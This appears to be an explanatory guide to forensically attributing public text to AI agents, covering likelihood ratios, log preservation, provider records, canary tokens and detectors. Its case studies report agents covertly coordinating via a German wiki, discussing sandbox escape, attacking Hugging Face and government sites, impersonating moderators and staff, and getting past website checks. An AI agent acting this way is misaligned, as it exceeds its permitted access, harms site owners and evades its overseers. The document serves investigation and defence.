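# Establishing who or what wrote a public text attributed to an AI agent, to forensic standards

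## What has to be proved and how strength of evidence is measured

Forensic attribution of agent-generated text means establishing who or what produced a public post, edit, article or message that an AI agent may have written. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to browse, run code or post. In September 2026, four researchers documented a large case in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It involved about 18,000 posts, most of them on a dormant German programming wiki. Nolan noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26".

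Those names are a good reason to suspect OpenAI's agents, but they are weak proof because anyone can type a name into an edit form, and some of the same posters also impersonated the wiki's moderators.

### Five questions inside one

To establish who wrote a text, an investigator has to answer at least five questions. Did a machine or a person write it? If a machine did, which model was it? Which deployment produced the text, meaning the particular running instance of the model with its own instructions, tools, account and network address? Who was the operator, the person or organisation that started the agent and controlled its instructions? How much of the wording, structure or ideas came from a person? Together, the answers make up the text's provenance.

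*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), a review of the research, makes some of the same distinctions. It lists "Is this AI-generated?", "Which model likely produced this?" and the degree of AI involvement as separate case questions, each with its own methods and ways of failing. Mikros writes as a linguist, and the list omits the deployment and the operator, which can seldom be identified from wording.

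In practice, answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If an examiner shows that a machine wrote a post, a great many models could still have produced it, and the finding does not support any one of them over the others. Knowing the company behind the model does not identify the model either, because a company may run several at once. In July 2026, in a separate incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in the investigation, the experiments involved had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model.

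Identifying the model does not establish which deployment produced the text. The provider, the company that serves the model and holds the records of its use, may run it on the same day for its own tests, a retailer's help desk and a hobbyist. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it without an outside provider.

Nor does the deployment's network address name the operator. OpenAI's developer documentation warns that its published address ranges identify traffic from an OpenAI-operated network, "not a specific user or workspace". Cryptographic signatures have a similar limit. A website can verify that a request came from ChatGPT agent, a product that browses on a user's behalf, yet Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the product as one that end users can control. (Cloudflare calls OpenAI the bot's "operator", which is a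 looser use of the word. OpenAI is the provider, and whoever gave the agent its instructions is the operator.)

Finally, an operator may have contributed every word of a post or none. The researchers believe OpenAI had set its agents on the German wiki a task of looking things up and had meant to block them from writing to the internet. If so, the operator was OpenAI and no employee asked for the posts. On Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, the worry is that people may be behind the posts. *Best Of Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that there were too many comments, arriving too fast, for people to be behind all of them. Its writer's own agent also produced similar comments when asked. But the post cautioned that any particularly interesting post might still be human-initiated. A conclusion about most posts on a site may therefore not hold for a disputed post, which is often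 disputed because it is unusual.

Inferring the model from the deployment is more reliable than inferring the deployment from the model. A provider's log that contains the exact text, sent from a known deployment, normally identifies the model as well. However, it does not show where the wording came from, since a person can give an agent a finished paragraph and tell it to post that.

### How a model writes and what it leaves behind

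A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers train it to predict the next token across a large body of text. To write, the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same request can therefore produce a different text each time, so an examiner who reruns a suspected prompt should not expect to get the disputed post back. Asking the model whether it wrote the post is also unreliable, because generating text leaves no record inside the model. Cheng and colleagues (2024), whose work Mikros reviews, found that even advanced models have difficulty detecting their own contributions.

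A chatbot returns its reply to a person, who decides whether to publish it. In an agent, some of the model's output is commands, such as "fetch this page" or "submit this form". Software carries them out, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times. So an agent can publish text that no person has read. Its commands also pass through other machines, any of which may log them.

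Evidence of provenance comes from three places. One is the text itself, including its vocabulary, punctuation, errors, recurring phrases and the things it refers to. This evidence lasts as long as a faithful copy does, but it is also the easiest for an imitator to fake.

A watermark is a statistical pattern put into text as it is generated, which a detector with the right key can find. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the software favours tokens from a "green list" each time it chooses one, and the detector checks whether the text contains more of these tokens than expected. Paraphrasing can destroy the pattern, and its absence means little unless the provider was using a watermark.

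Records kept around the text, such as a wiki's edit history, a server's logs or a provider's account data and transcripts, bear most directly on the deployment and the operator, but the people who need them often cannot get them. The wiki researchers had the public traces but none of OpenAI's internal data. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that some of their conclusions were therefore educated guesses, including that the agents were OpenAI's. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, so Redwood Research could name models and estimate how many agents had taken part.

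### Error rates, likelihood ratios and prior odds

A test for machine writing has two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags as machine-written, and the false-negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it classifies as human.

The likelihood ratio puts the two rates together. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under a stated alternative. When the evidence is a flag from such a test,

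likelihood ratio = (1 − false-negative rate) ÷ false-positive rate.

A ratio above 1 supports the first explanation, a ratio below 1 supports the alternative, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence is useless for choosing between them. How far anyone should then believe the explanation depends also on the prior odds, the odds on it before the evidence in question comes in. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, connects them:

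posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Suppose a test flags 90% of machine-written texts and 1% of human-written ones. The likelihood ratio for a flag is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. If an examiner runs the test on a forum with one machine-written post for every 1,000 human ones, the posterior odds that a machine wrote a flagged post are 90 to 1,000, a probability of 90 in 1,090, or about 8%. Among 100,100 posts, the test would flag 90 of the 100 written by machines, but also 1,000 of the 100,000 written by people. If the prior odds had been even, the same flag would have raised the probability to about 99%.

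A modest change in the false-positive rate matters as much as a change in the prior odds. According to Mikros's summary, Rashidi and colleagues (2023) found that detection software misclassified around 8% of human-written medical manuscripts for some types of journal. If the false-positive rate is 8% rather than 1%, and the software still catches 90% of machine-written texts, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to about 11.

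| Prior odds on a machine | Probability after a flag, 1% false positives | Probability after a flag, 8% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 8% | 1% |
| 1 to 100 | 47% | 10% |
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 53% |
| Even | 99% | 92% |

A clean result is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio in the invented test is 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about one tenth, so it cuts the odds that a machine wrote the text by a factor of about ten but does not rule out a machine author.

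This arithmetic helps avoid an error that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to hear that "the test flags only 1% of human texts" and conclude that "there is only a 1% chance that a human wrote this". On the forum above, the chance that a human wrote the flagged post is about 92%.

Prior odds have to come from outside the test. The German wiki had received 20 edits in a decade before thousands arrived within weeks, and that alone makes automation likely before anyone examines the text. The circumstances are often less informative, and reasonable people will start from different odds, so forensic examiners commonly report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury.

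The phrase "a stated alternative" in the definition also does a good deal of work. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) gives the share of suspected edits on the wiki that came from Microsoft Azure addresses as 98.5%. Azure is a commercial cloud service. Against the alternative that hobbyists were typing at home, the figure is powerful evidence for OpenAI's agents. Against the alternative that some other Azure customer was running agents, it is worth very little. The account names work the other way round: another company's agents would hardly call themselves "OpenAIResearcher" by accident, whereas a hoaxer who wanted to implicate OpenAI would choose exactly such a name. There is no single strength of evidence to report for either fact until someone says what it is supposed to exclude. (How to multiply several likelihood ratios together,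 and when that is wrong, is a separate problem.)

### What a forensic standard adds to accuracy

Developers tend to describe a detector by its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. But detectors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how strongly a flag supports machine authorship. On a benchmark with equal numbers of human and machine texts, an accuracy of 98% means that the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 4%. If all the errors are false positives, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 25. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% and the false-negative rate is 3.9%, the ratio is about 960. Equal numbers of human and machine texts also mean even prior odds, which are rare in real cases.

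For a forensic method to be useful to a court, the examiner has to state the competing hypotheses, which should include inconvenient ones. Mikros recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis even in traditional cases, where the question is whether a named person wrote a text.

The error rates must also come from conditions like those of the case. In a study that Mikros describes, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. One detector flagged nearly 98% of them as machine-written, although the detectors rarely misjudged native speakers. Even if that detector caught every machine-written text, its flag on such an essay would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.98, or 1.02, which is almost no evidence that a machine wrote it. The test texts should therefore match the disputed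 one in language, genre, length and kind of writer, and the machine samples should come from the right generation of models. Error rates from newspaper articles are a poor guide to the terse, link-filled notes that agents may leave on a message board.

The number of test texts also limits how strong the evidence can be. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a detector that flags none of 300 human texts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 1%. The data therefore cannot support a likelihood ratio much above 100.

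Finally, another examiner must be able to repeat the procedure. The original examiner fixes the software version, settings and threshold for a flag before looking at the result, and keeps the exact input. Otherwise, the published error rates no longer apply. For example, if an examiner runs five independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and reports whichever one raises a flag, the combined false-positive rate is nearly 5%. US federal judges consider related questions when they assess expert methods under the Daubert factors: testing, peer review, error rate, standards and acceptance.

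### Leads, accusations and verdicts

An investigative lead needs less proof than this, because it only has to justify the next step. A flag that raises the probability from 0.1% to 8% is more than enough to justify requesting a log. Within hours of the first news report about the wiki, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and reused phrases. A search that wide will also turn up copies, jokes and coincidences, so each match starts from low prior odds, which is tolerable when a false lead wastes only an afternoon.

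A public accusation harms someone other than the accuser. No judge checks it beforehand, and the accused party may be the only one with the records that would settle the matter. The accuser should therefore seriously test innocent explanations, claim no more than the evidence supports, and release data that others can examine. The wiki researchers did this fairly well. They wrote that the posters "appear to be internal OpenAI agents", called their account a best guess and released the posts for others to analyse. The next day, OpenAI said that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). This statement was new evidence from the party best placed to know, but it does not show that names and addresses would have been enough proof if the company had denied everything.

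The law sets the threshold for a verdict. An American civil claim usually requires that a fact be more likely than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts are generally unwilling to express as a number. A flag that brings the probability to 99% clears the civil threshold if the error rates hold for this text and the prior odds were even. Even then, it does so for only one question. If the dispute is whether a particular customer told an agent to publish a libel, the flag is no evidence of who the operator was or what the customer asked for, and the claimant must prove both by other means.

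## Preserving the text and tracing it through logs and provider records

Those other means are mostly records, many of which do not last long. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, a moderator of DSEWiki, the German wiki where the agents posted, first removed their messages as spam on 2 June 2026, nine days after their first successful edit. DSEWiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, and Fractal, another site the agents used, saves every edit longer than 100, but shorter edits may leave no trace. The researchers at collusion.wiki therefore could not recover a few of the deleted pages. If the agents often left short notes, the surviving record contains too few of them, and any measurement of the agents' style based on it will be biased.

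### Saving the page before it changes

An examiner should copy the page before contacting the site's owner, the poster or a journalist, since doing so may lead someone to delete it. The website's server logs are the next most urgent, because many sites overwrite them after days or weeks. Cloud and AI companies also keep records for limited periods, so a request to preserve those should go out early too.

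A screenshot leaves out whatever the browser does not display, which may include text that only software will read. The examiner should also save the page's source code, the server's response, the full address, the revision number and the time in UTC. Pasting the text into a word processor can change its quotation marks and remove invisible characters, and later tests may depend on both.

The examiner then computes a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula such as SHA-256 derives from every byte of the file. Changing even one comma produces a completely different string, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that the file is the same one the examiner saved. It does not show that the page was genuine, since a forger can hash a fake too. To establish that the page was genuine, the examiner needs a second capture by somebody with no stake in the case, such as a public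 web archive.

Converting a file to another format changes its hash, even if every word stays the same. Willison, for example, turned the researchers' published data into a 68-megabyte database, which is much easier to search. An examiner who works from a copy like this should also keep the original and note each conversion in the chain of custody, a running record of who held each item, when, and what they did with it.

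Edit histories are more useful than snapshots because they preserve successive versions, each with a time and an account name or address. The wiki researchers used them to reconstruct deleted pages, which they host in their own copy of the wiki. They removed personal information and left out human traffic, apart from moderators deleting the agents' posts. That protects the wiki's ordinary users, but outsiders must go back to the wiki itself to estimate how often the researchers mistook a person's edit for an agent's. The wiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, so examiners should record the time and address of each visit to avoid later mistaking their own traffic for evidence.

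NIST, the US standards agency, divides forensic work on computer data into four phases in its guide SP 800-86 (2006). During collection, the examiner identifies, labels and acquires the data while protecting its integrity. During examination, the examiner extracts the relevant part, such as the edits from a particular set of addresses. During analysis, the examiner uses that part to answer the questions of the case. During reporting, the examiner explains the methods, the choice of tools and any remaining uncertainty.

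The guide is older than today's language models, but its division between examination and analysis helps examiners avoid an easy mistake. An examiner who extracts edits because they sound like an AI agent will inevitably find that they sound like an AI agent. The examiner should extract edits by one property, such as their time or address, and test them on another.

### The records and who holds them

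An agent's request to post something usually passes through a cloud company's network, and sometimes a proxy, before it reaches the website, so several organisations may hold a record of it.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can link | How an examiner can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit history | The website | A text to a time and an account name | The poster chose the name; short or deleted edits may be missing |
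| Server log | The website or its host | A request to an address and to the software's declared name | The address may belong to a proxy; anyone can declare a false name |
| Address assignment | The cloud company or internet provider | An address to a customer | The address may have changed hands; the customer may be a reseller or a victim of hacking |
| Account data | The AI provider | A session to a registration, a payment and a login | False details, shared accounts and stolen ones |
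| Transcript | The AI provider or the operator | The exact text to a model, its instructions and its tools | The company may have deleted or redacted parts; a person may have supplied the words |
| Scans and archived copies | Outside services | A request to a time and a target | The service kept only what came its way |

Many customers can share an IP address at the same moment, so a request to a cloud company should include the exact time and, if the website logged it, the port number that distinguishes one connection from another. An examiner who overlooks a time zone difference, such as Germany being two hours ahead of UTC in summer, could match a wiki edit to the wrong customer's session.

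The name that visiting software declares is easier to fake than an address. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, websites can recognise ChatGPT by its declared names and by its address ranges. An examiner should check the two together, against the ranges that OpenAI was publishing on the day of the request. (A cryptographic signature is harder to forge, if the site kept it.)

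A transcript is usually the best record. If a provider finds the disputed text inside a command to submit a form, sent seconds before the edit appeared, coincidence is very unlikely. The transcript may also contain the instructions that led to the post, which are the most direct evidence of what a person asked for.

### Asking companies for user records

AI and cloud companies seldom hand over customer records voluntarily, so the examiner's client usually needs legal help. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the government require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while it obtains a court order or other legal process. A subpoena can be enough for basic account details, but the government generally needs a warrant for the content of messages. Congress passed the Act in 1986 with email and telephone companies in mind, and how it applies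 to chatbot conversations is less settled.

Investigators can use a warrant to identify an account from text it produced. Forbes reported in October 2025 that US Homeland Security investigators had asked OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user based on particular prompts that a suspect had quoted to an undercover agent. For an AI agent's public post, the equivalent demand would include the exact wording, the minute it appeared and the address it came from. The provider can search for those details, but would probably refuse a demand for "all records of agents posting on wikis".

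Private parties can send a preservation letter, sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena to identify the defendant. Courts can also override a company's normal deletion schedule. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, and this duty lasted until that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Such a sample may help measure how often a model reproduces news articles, but it is of little use for identifying who posted a text.

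If a provider reports that it found nothing, the examiner needs to know what it searched, how far back its records went and whether the customer's contract provided for keeping no transcripts. Without these details, the answer is weak evidence that the text came from somewhere else.

### Setting a trap with canary tokens

If the agents are still active, an examiner can plant canary tokens as well as study the records the agents leave. A canary token is a unique web address or string of characters used only to reveal that someone has read or copied it. For example, an examiner might put a different made-up reference number on each of five pages. If one of the numbers later appears in a public post, the poster almost certainly got it from the page where the examiner put it, directly or through somebody else.

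A long random number is very unlikely to be matched by chance, but it could have been copied. Search engines, security scanners and curious people also follow links. A sensible control is to put a second token on a similar page that the suspected agents have no reason to visit. If visitors trigger both tokens equally often, a hit on the first is not evidence that those agents visited.

Something similar happened in October 2026. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) followed a group of agents that made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from the Chinese map service Amap between 28 September and 8 October. The investigators published a preliminary report while the agents were still running, and a message in one of the agents' drop boxes then suggested that the agents had seen it. So the investigators added text to the report, invisible to human readers, that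 offered to fetch web data for agents. In reality, the investigators and a Claude agent ran the service and used it to ask the agents questions.

One agent described itself as "an automated research agent", but later wrote that it was running in a Tencent sandbox, a closed environment for running code. It declined to give further technical details for security reasons. The exchange is good evidence that an active agent had read the hidden text, but weaker evidence that the agent was running in a Tencent sandbox, because a model can be wrong about its own surroundings and an agent that has read a report about itself can repeat the report's claims. Some agents in the group also called themselves Claude, probably wrongly. The investigators had separate evidence from the agents' code that it ran on Tencent's cloud, which is a safer basis for the attribution.

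Contacting agents this way also changes the evidence. After the first message, the investigators could no longer treat the agents' behaviour as independent of their own actions, so an examiner should finish collecting the undisturbed records before sending one.

### The DSEWiki evidence, clue by clue

The wiki researchers' case for OpenAI's involvement rested on several public clues.

Published figures for the size of the case differ. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts, while *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), Geo News' reprint of the Reuters story, gives more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki. The larger figure probably includes other wikis, because the researchers write only that most of the activity was on DSEWiki. Ars Technica, however, places all 18,000 messages there. An examiner who repeats either figure should say which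 sites it covers and whether it counts posts or saved edits.

The pace is strong evidence of automation. Willison's timeline has about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, which averages more than one a minute, day and night. On 19 June, one poster noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. The speed and the observation together are hard to explain without language models, because a simple script could post that fast but would not have detected the pattern.

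The subject matter slightly narrows the list of possible sources. The posters were working through series of timed research questions, usually five at a time. AI companies use such exercises to train and test models, but others do too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during an evaluation that involved another company, Trajectory Labs.

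Ars Technica reports 3,700 distinct names across the 18,000 messages, or roughly five messages per name, so the names look like labels that agents made up as they went along rather than lasting accounts. They are a form of self-identification, and models are unreliable at identifying themselves.

OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models there, so a customer's agents could have had the same addresses. The researchers also found agents using Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean and the anonymity network Tor, so an examiner who collected only the Azure edits would miss some of the activity.

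OpenAI's fetch tool is another possible link. When a ChatGPT user asks for a web page, the tool requests it under the name ChatGPT-User. If the tool requests an obscure wiki page within minutes of an edit, whoever prompted the request probably did not find the page through a search engine. They may have been the operator or one of the agents, but an outside customer following the posts could paste the address into ChatGPT just as quickly.

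The later visits are more informative. The first visits to the wiki from addresses that the researchers connected with OpenAI came on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped the next day. Suppose the visits were unrelated to the stop, and the first was equally likely to fall on any of the 104 days from the first successful edit to the publication of the report. The chance that it would fall on the day of the stop or the day before is 2 in 104, or about 2%. If a connection between the visit and the stop made that timing nearly certain, the likelihood ratio for a connection would be about 50. The real ratio is probably lower, because the surge of edits from 16 June made the wiki easier to notice that week.

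The agents' tests could have ended on their own, or the moderator could have driven them off. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, report evidence against the second explanation. Working with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, they found thousands of similar requests in the public records of a web security service, many aimed at the same data sources as the wiki agents' requests. That activity collapsed on the same day that the wiki tests stopped. A moderator of a German wiki could not have stopped it, so the likelier cause is something the two sets of agents shared. Some agents edited the wiki again on 1 and 2 July, but on a different topic.

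Visits came from thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses on 26 June, four days after the agents had stopped posting, which suggests that people at the company were sharing the link. The visits are evidence of what OpenAI knew, but they don't show who had been posting.

An outside customer could explain nearly all of this evidence. The customer's agents would run on OpenAI's models, might well give themselves OpenAI-sounding names and could easily use Azure addresses. If OpenAI's staff had noticed the misuse, they would have looked at the wiki and suspended the account, which would explain the visits and why the activity stopped. The main evidence against this explanation is the scale of the testing, together with names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Before the company commented,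 then, the evidence favoured OpenAI as the operator but did not rule out a customer.

OpenAI's confirmation settled that question for the wiki activity as a whole but, as Nolan pointed out, the company did not say what it had known or when it had learned of the activity. The European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents, and two days for the most severe, so the date bears on whether OpenAI reported in time. The confirmation also does not authenticate every post, because a person could have added messages to the same pages. To authenticate a disputed message, someone would still have to find it in OpenAI's transcripts.

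### Looking for the same agents elsewhere

Once the posts were published, other investigators could search for similar ones, and their counts of sites soon diverged. According to Axios, a group of volunteers called Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, while the original researchers added 10 to their report. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) put the number of further sites at 12 or more. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* reported that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had identified 18. These figures should not be added together, because the lists can overlap, the investigators stopped counting on different days, and they had no common rule for how much evidence a site needed. Most of the volunteers' finds were only a handful of posts, and much of this material had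 not been independently confirmed.

The investigators matched usernames, identical strings of data and similar messages. A match is stronger evidence when the matching item is rarer. If a phrase turns up by chance on one site in 100,000, a search of a million sites will produce about ten false matches. A long random string almost never recurs by chance, but a string copied from a public database might appear in the output of two unrelated agents because both looked up the same statistic.

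Matching an agent's task to a benchmark has the same weakness, because anyone testing an agent on that benchmark would send it after the same data. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) describes more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. The data they sought appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark. In a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) did "not confidently attribute" the requests to OpenAI, although the tactics were consistent with earlier behaviour by OpenAI's agents.

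That restraint seems right, because OpenAI's models are not the only ones that use these tactics. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's 14 October post about benchmark runs in which models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok also tried to get past website checks. Two other posts from that month give the model and operator as unknown.

Cable and colleagues graded the findings in their first report by confidence. They linked two of three hacking attempts to the wiki agents by shared targets, tactics and timing, and left the third without a firm link. They also rated the activity from November 2025 as weaker evidence than the activity from March 2026 onwards. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The announcement probably covered one of the two linked attempts.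 If so, it is a useful check on the researchers' method, but one success is not enough to estimate an error rate.

Site owners can trace a text better than outsiders can because they have their own logs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its sites and published a list of edits it attributed to OpenAI's agents. However, Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation wrote only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents.

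Examiners may find logs in places they don't expect. At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page had recorded agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The entries also contained the agents' queries for crime data and somebody's access key, as Nolan reported. An examiner who finds a secret like that should seal the original, work from a redacted copy, and hash each separately.

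Publicity makes these matches less reliable. After the researchers published their data on 4 September, a prankster could imitate the agents' names and phrases in a few minutes. Agents can also pick them up from the web without intending to deceive, as the Tencent case suggests. A match is therefore stronger evidence if an independent archive shows that the post was online before 4 September. Copying was possible before then too, because the wiki was public from the start, but far fewer people knew about it.

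Secondary accounts can introduce errors. The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, and some of its summaries are labelled "AI generated". The first successful edit to the German wiki was on 24 May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in "spring 2024", and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023. Someone who relied on either entry might ask a provider for logs from the wrong year and take the empty reply as evidence that the provider's agents weren't involved.

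### Two cases that provider records resolved

The July attack on Hugging Face shows that a victim may not be able to find out much alone. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July but could not at first name the model behind it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

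A provider's early denial may mean only that nobody has searched its records. If asked on 17 July whether OpenAI's models were involved, an honest employee might well have said no. The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July, so the relevant records existed, but the company had not yet connected them with it. An examiner should therefore ask again later, giving specific times and addresses.

In the second case, OpenAI reported on its customers rather than on itself. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a network connected with Iran that the company called "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists, including "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Michael Harrison", and offered their articles to small and medium-sized online outlets around the world. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) puts the output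 at nearly 100 articles.

An editor who received one of these articles saw an English text and an author biography that usually gave the United States as home. OpenAI could also see that the operators typed their instructions in Persian, had ChatGPT check and revise the articles, and used it to write the cover letters to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The account records let OpenAI connect several apparently unrelated authors, whose connection might not have been clear from their published articles.

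The link to Iran is less certain than the link between the authors. People write Persian in many countries, and the operators hid their location with VPNs, which replace a user's internet address with another. The name "Michael Harrison" gives the Iranian link some outside support, because it had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign on its platforms. But a shared name is modest evidence, and it applies to only one of the seven authors. The records also do not establish who wrote the drafts that ChatGPT revised.

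### How far to trust an interested party

Companies have reasons to be selective about what they disclose, and those reasons affect how much weight a statement deserves. An admission against the company's own interest is usually strong evidence. As an invented example, suppose a company would admit to a true accusation half the time and wrongly admit to a false one only once in 1,000 cases. Its admission would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500. If it said nothing, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.999, or about one half, so silence would only halve the odds that the accusation was true. For the same reason, OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki activity deserves great weight, while its silence about other sites deserves little. According to SiliconANGLE, the company was still notifying parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

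Reports about customers are different. OpenAI had something to gain from catching an influence operation, and the people it accused were unlikely to contest the evidence. The finding may still be true, but an examiner should ask for the underlying records rather than cite the announcement as proof.

Independent access can help, depending on its terms. After the Hugging Face attack, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days without payment from the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. That is much better than a press release because outsiders read the transcripts and could have contradicted the company.

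But the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's handling of the affair. The wiki agents had been most active from 16 to 22 June. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the start of the period METR investigated to 26 June, which is still too late to include that activity. The investigators' report, published on 26 August, did not explicitly mention the wiki. The public learned of it nine days later from people who had only the public traces.

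Nolan's article quotes critics who drew a harsher conclusion. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms had made an independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal objected that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for their next visit. Krueger's worry is about incentives and does not show that anyone softened a finding. The narrow scope is the more serious problem for an examiner, because even an honest investigator cannot report on records they weren't given.

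In a lawsuit, a party that distrusts a provider can ask the court to let its own expert run agreed searches over the full records, and to make the provider disclose its retention rules and any deletions in the relevant period. The expert should also search for a few texts known to have come from the provider's models at known times. If the search misses those, its failure to find the disputed post is very weak evidence that the provider's models didn't produce it.

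## Deciding whether a machine wrote the text

An examiner who cannot get a provider's records has to start from the text's wording. The usual tool is a detector, which scores a text and flags it as machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, and others learn from labelled examples. Experienced human readers can also identify machine-written text.

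### Measuring predictability

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so an examiner can run one over a finished text and record the probability of each token that actually came next. Text from a model tends to consist of tokens that models rate as likely. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A low value is weak evidence of machine writing, because some text, such as a standard contract clause, is predictable even when a person writes it.

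Later methods therefore compare the text's probability with a baseline. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and checks how far its probability falls, since a model's own output tends to be more probable than slight variations of it. Fast-DetectGPT compares the tokens in the text with others that the model could have produced in the same places. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with a measure of how well one model predicts another's output, which partly corrects for subjects that make any writer's text hard to predict.

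To set a threshold, the examiner scores a collection of human texts and picks a value that only, say, 1% of them exceed. This takes at least 99 texts, and even then the false-positive rate is only approximate. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) simulated a 1% threshold set on 100 texts and found that the actual false-positive rate mostly fell between 0.02% and 3.7%.

The human texts must also be about as long as the disputed one. These scores are averages over tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more. If the typical human score stays the same at every length, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate at length n₀ gives, at length n,

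false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n ÷ n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At half the length the rate is 5%, and at a quarter it is 12%. On real text, a Binoculars threshold meant to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens flagged 29% of those of 10 tokens. Plain log-likelihood erred in the other direction and flagged only 1%, because a model with little context finds any short passage hard to predict. That detector also missed nearly all the short machine passages.

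Setting a separate threshold for each text length fixes the false-positive rate, but short texts still provide less evidence. At a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens and 11% at 10, so the likelihood ratio for a flag falls from about 12 to about 2. The length a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average difference between human and machine tokens, so halving the difference quadruples the text needed. For log-likelihood, Janga and Zhan estimate that catching 80% of machine passages would take about 1,100 tokens. They tested open detectors built on old scoring models, and commercial products do better on short texts.

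### Training a classifier

A developer builds a trained classifier by collecting human and machine texts and training a model to tell them apart. The output is usually a score between 0 and 1. This score is not the probability that a machine wrote the text, although it looks like one, and 0.7 from one product can mean something quite different from 0.7 from another.

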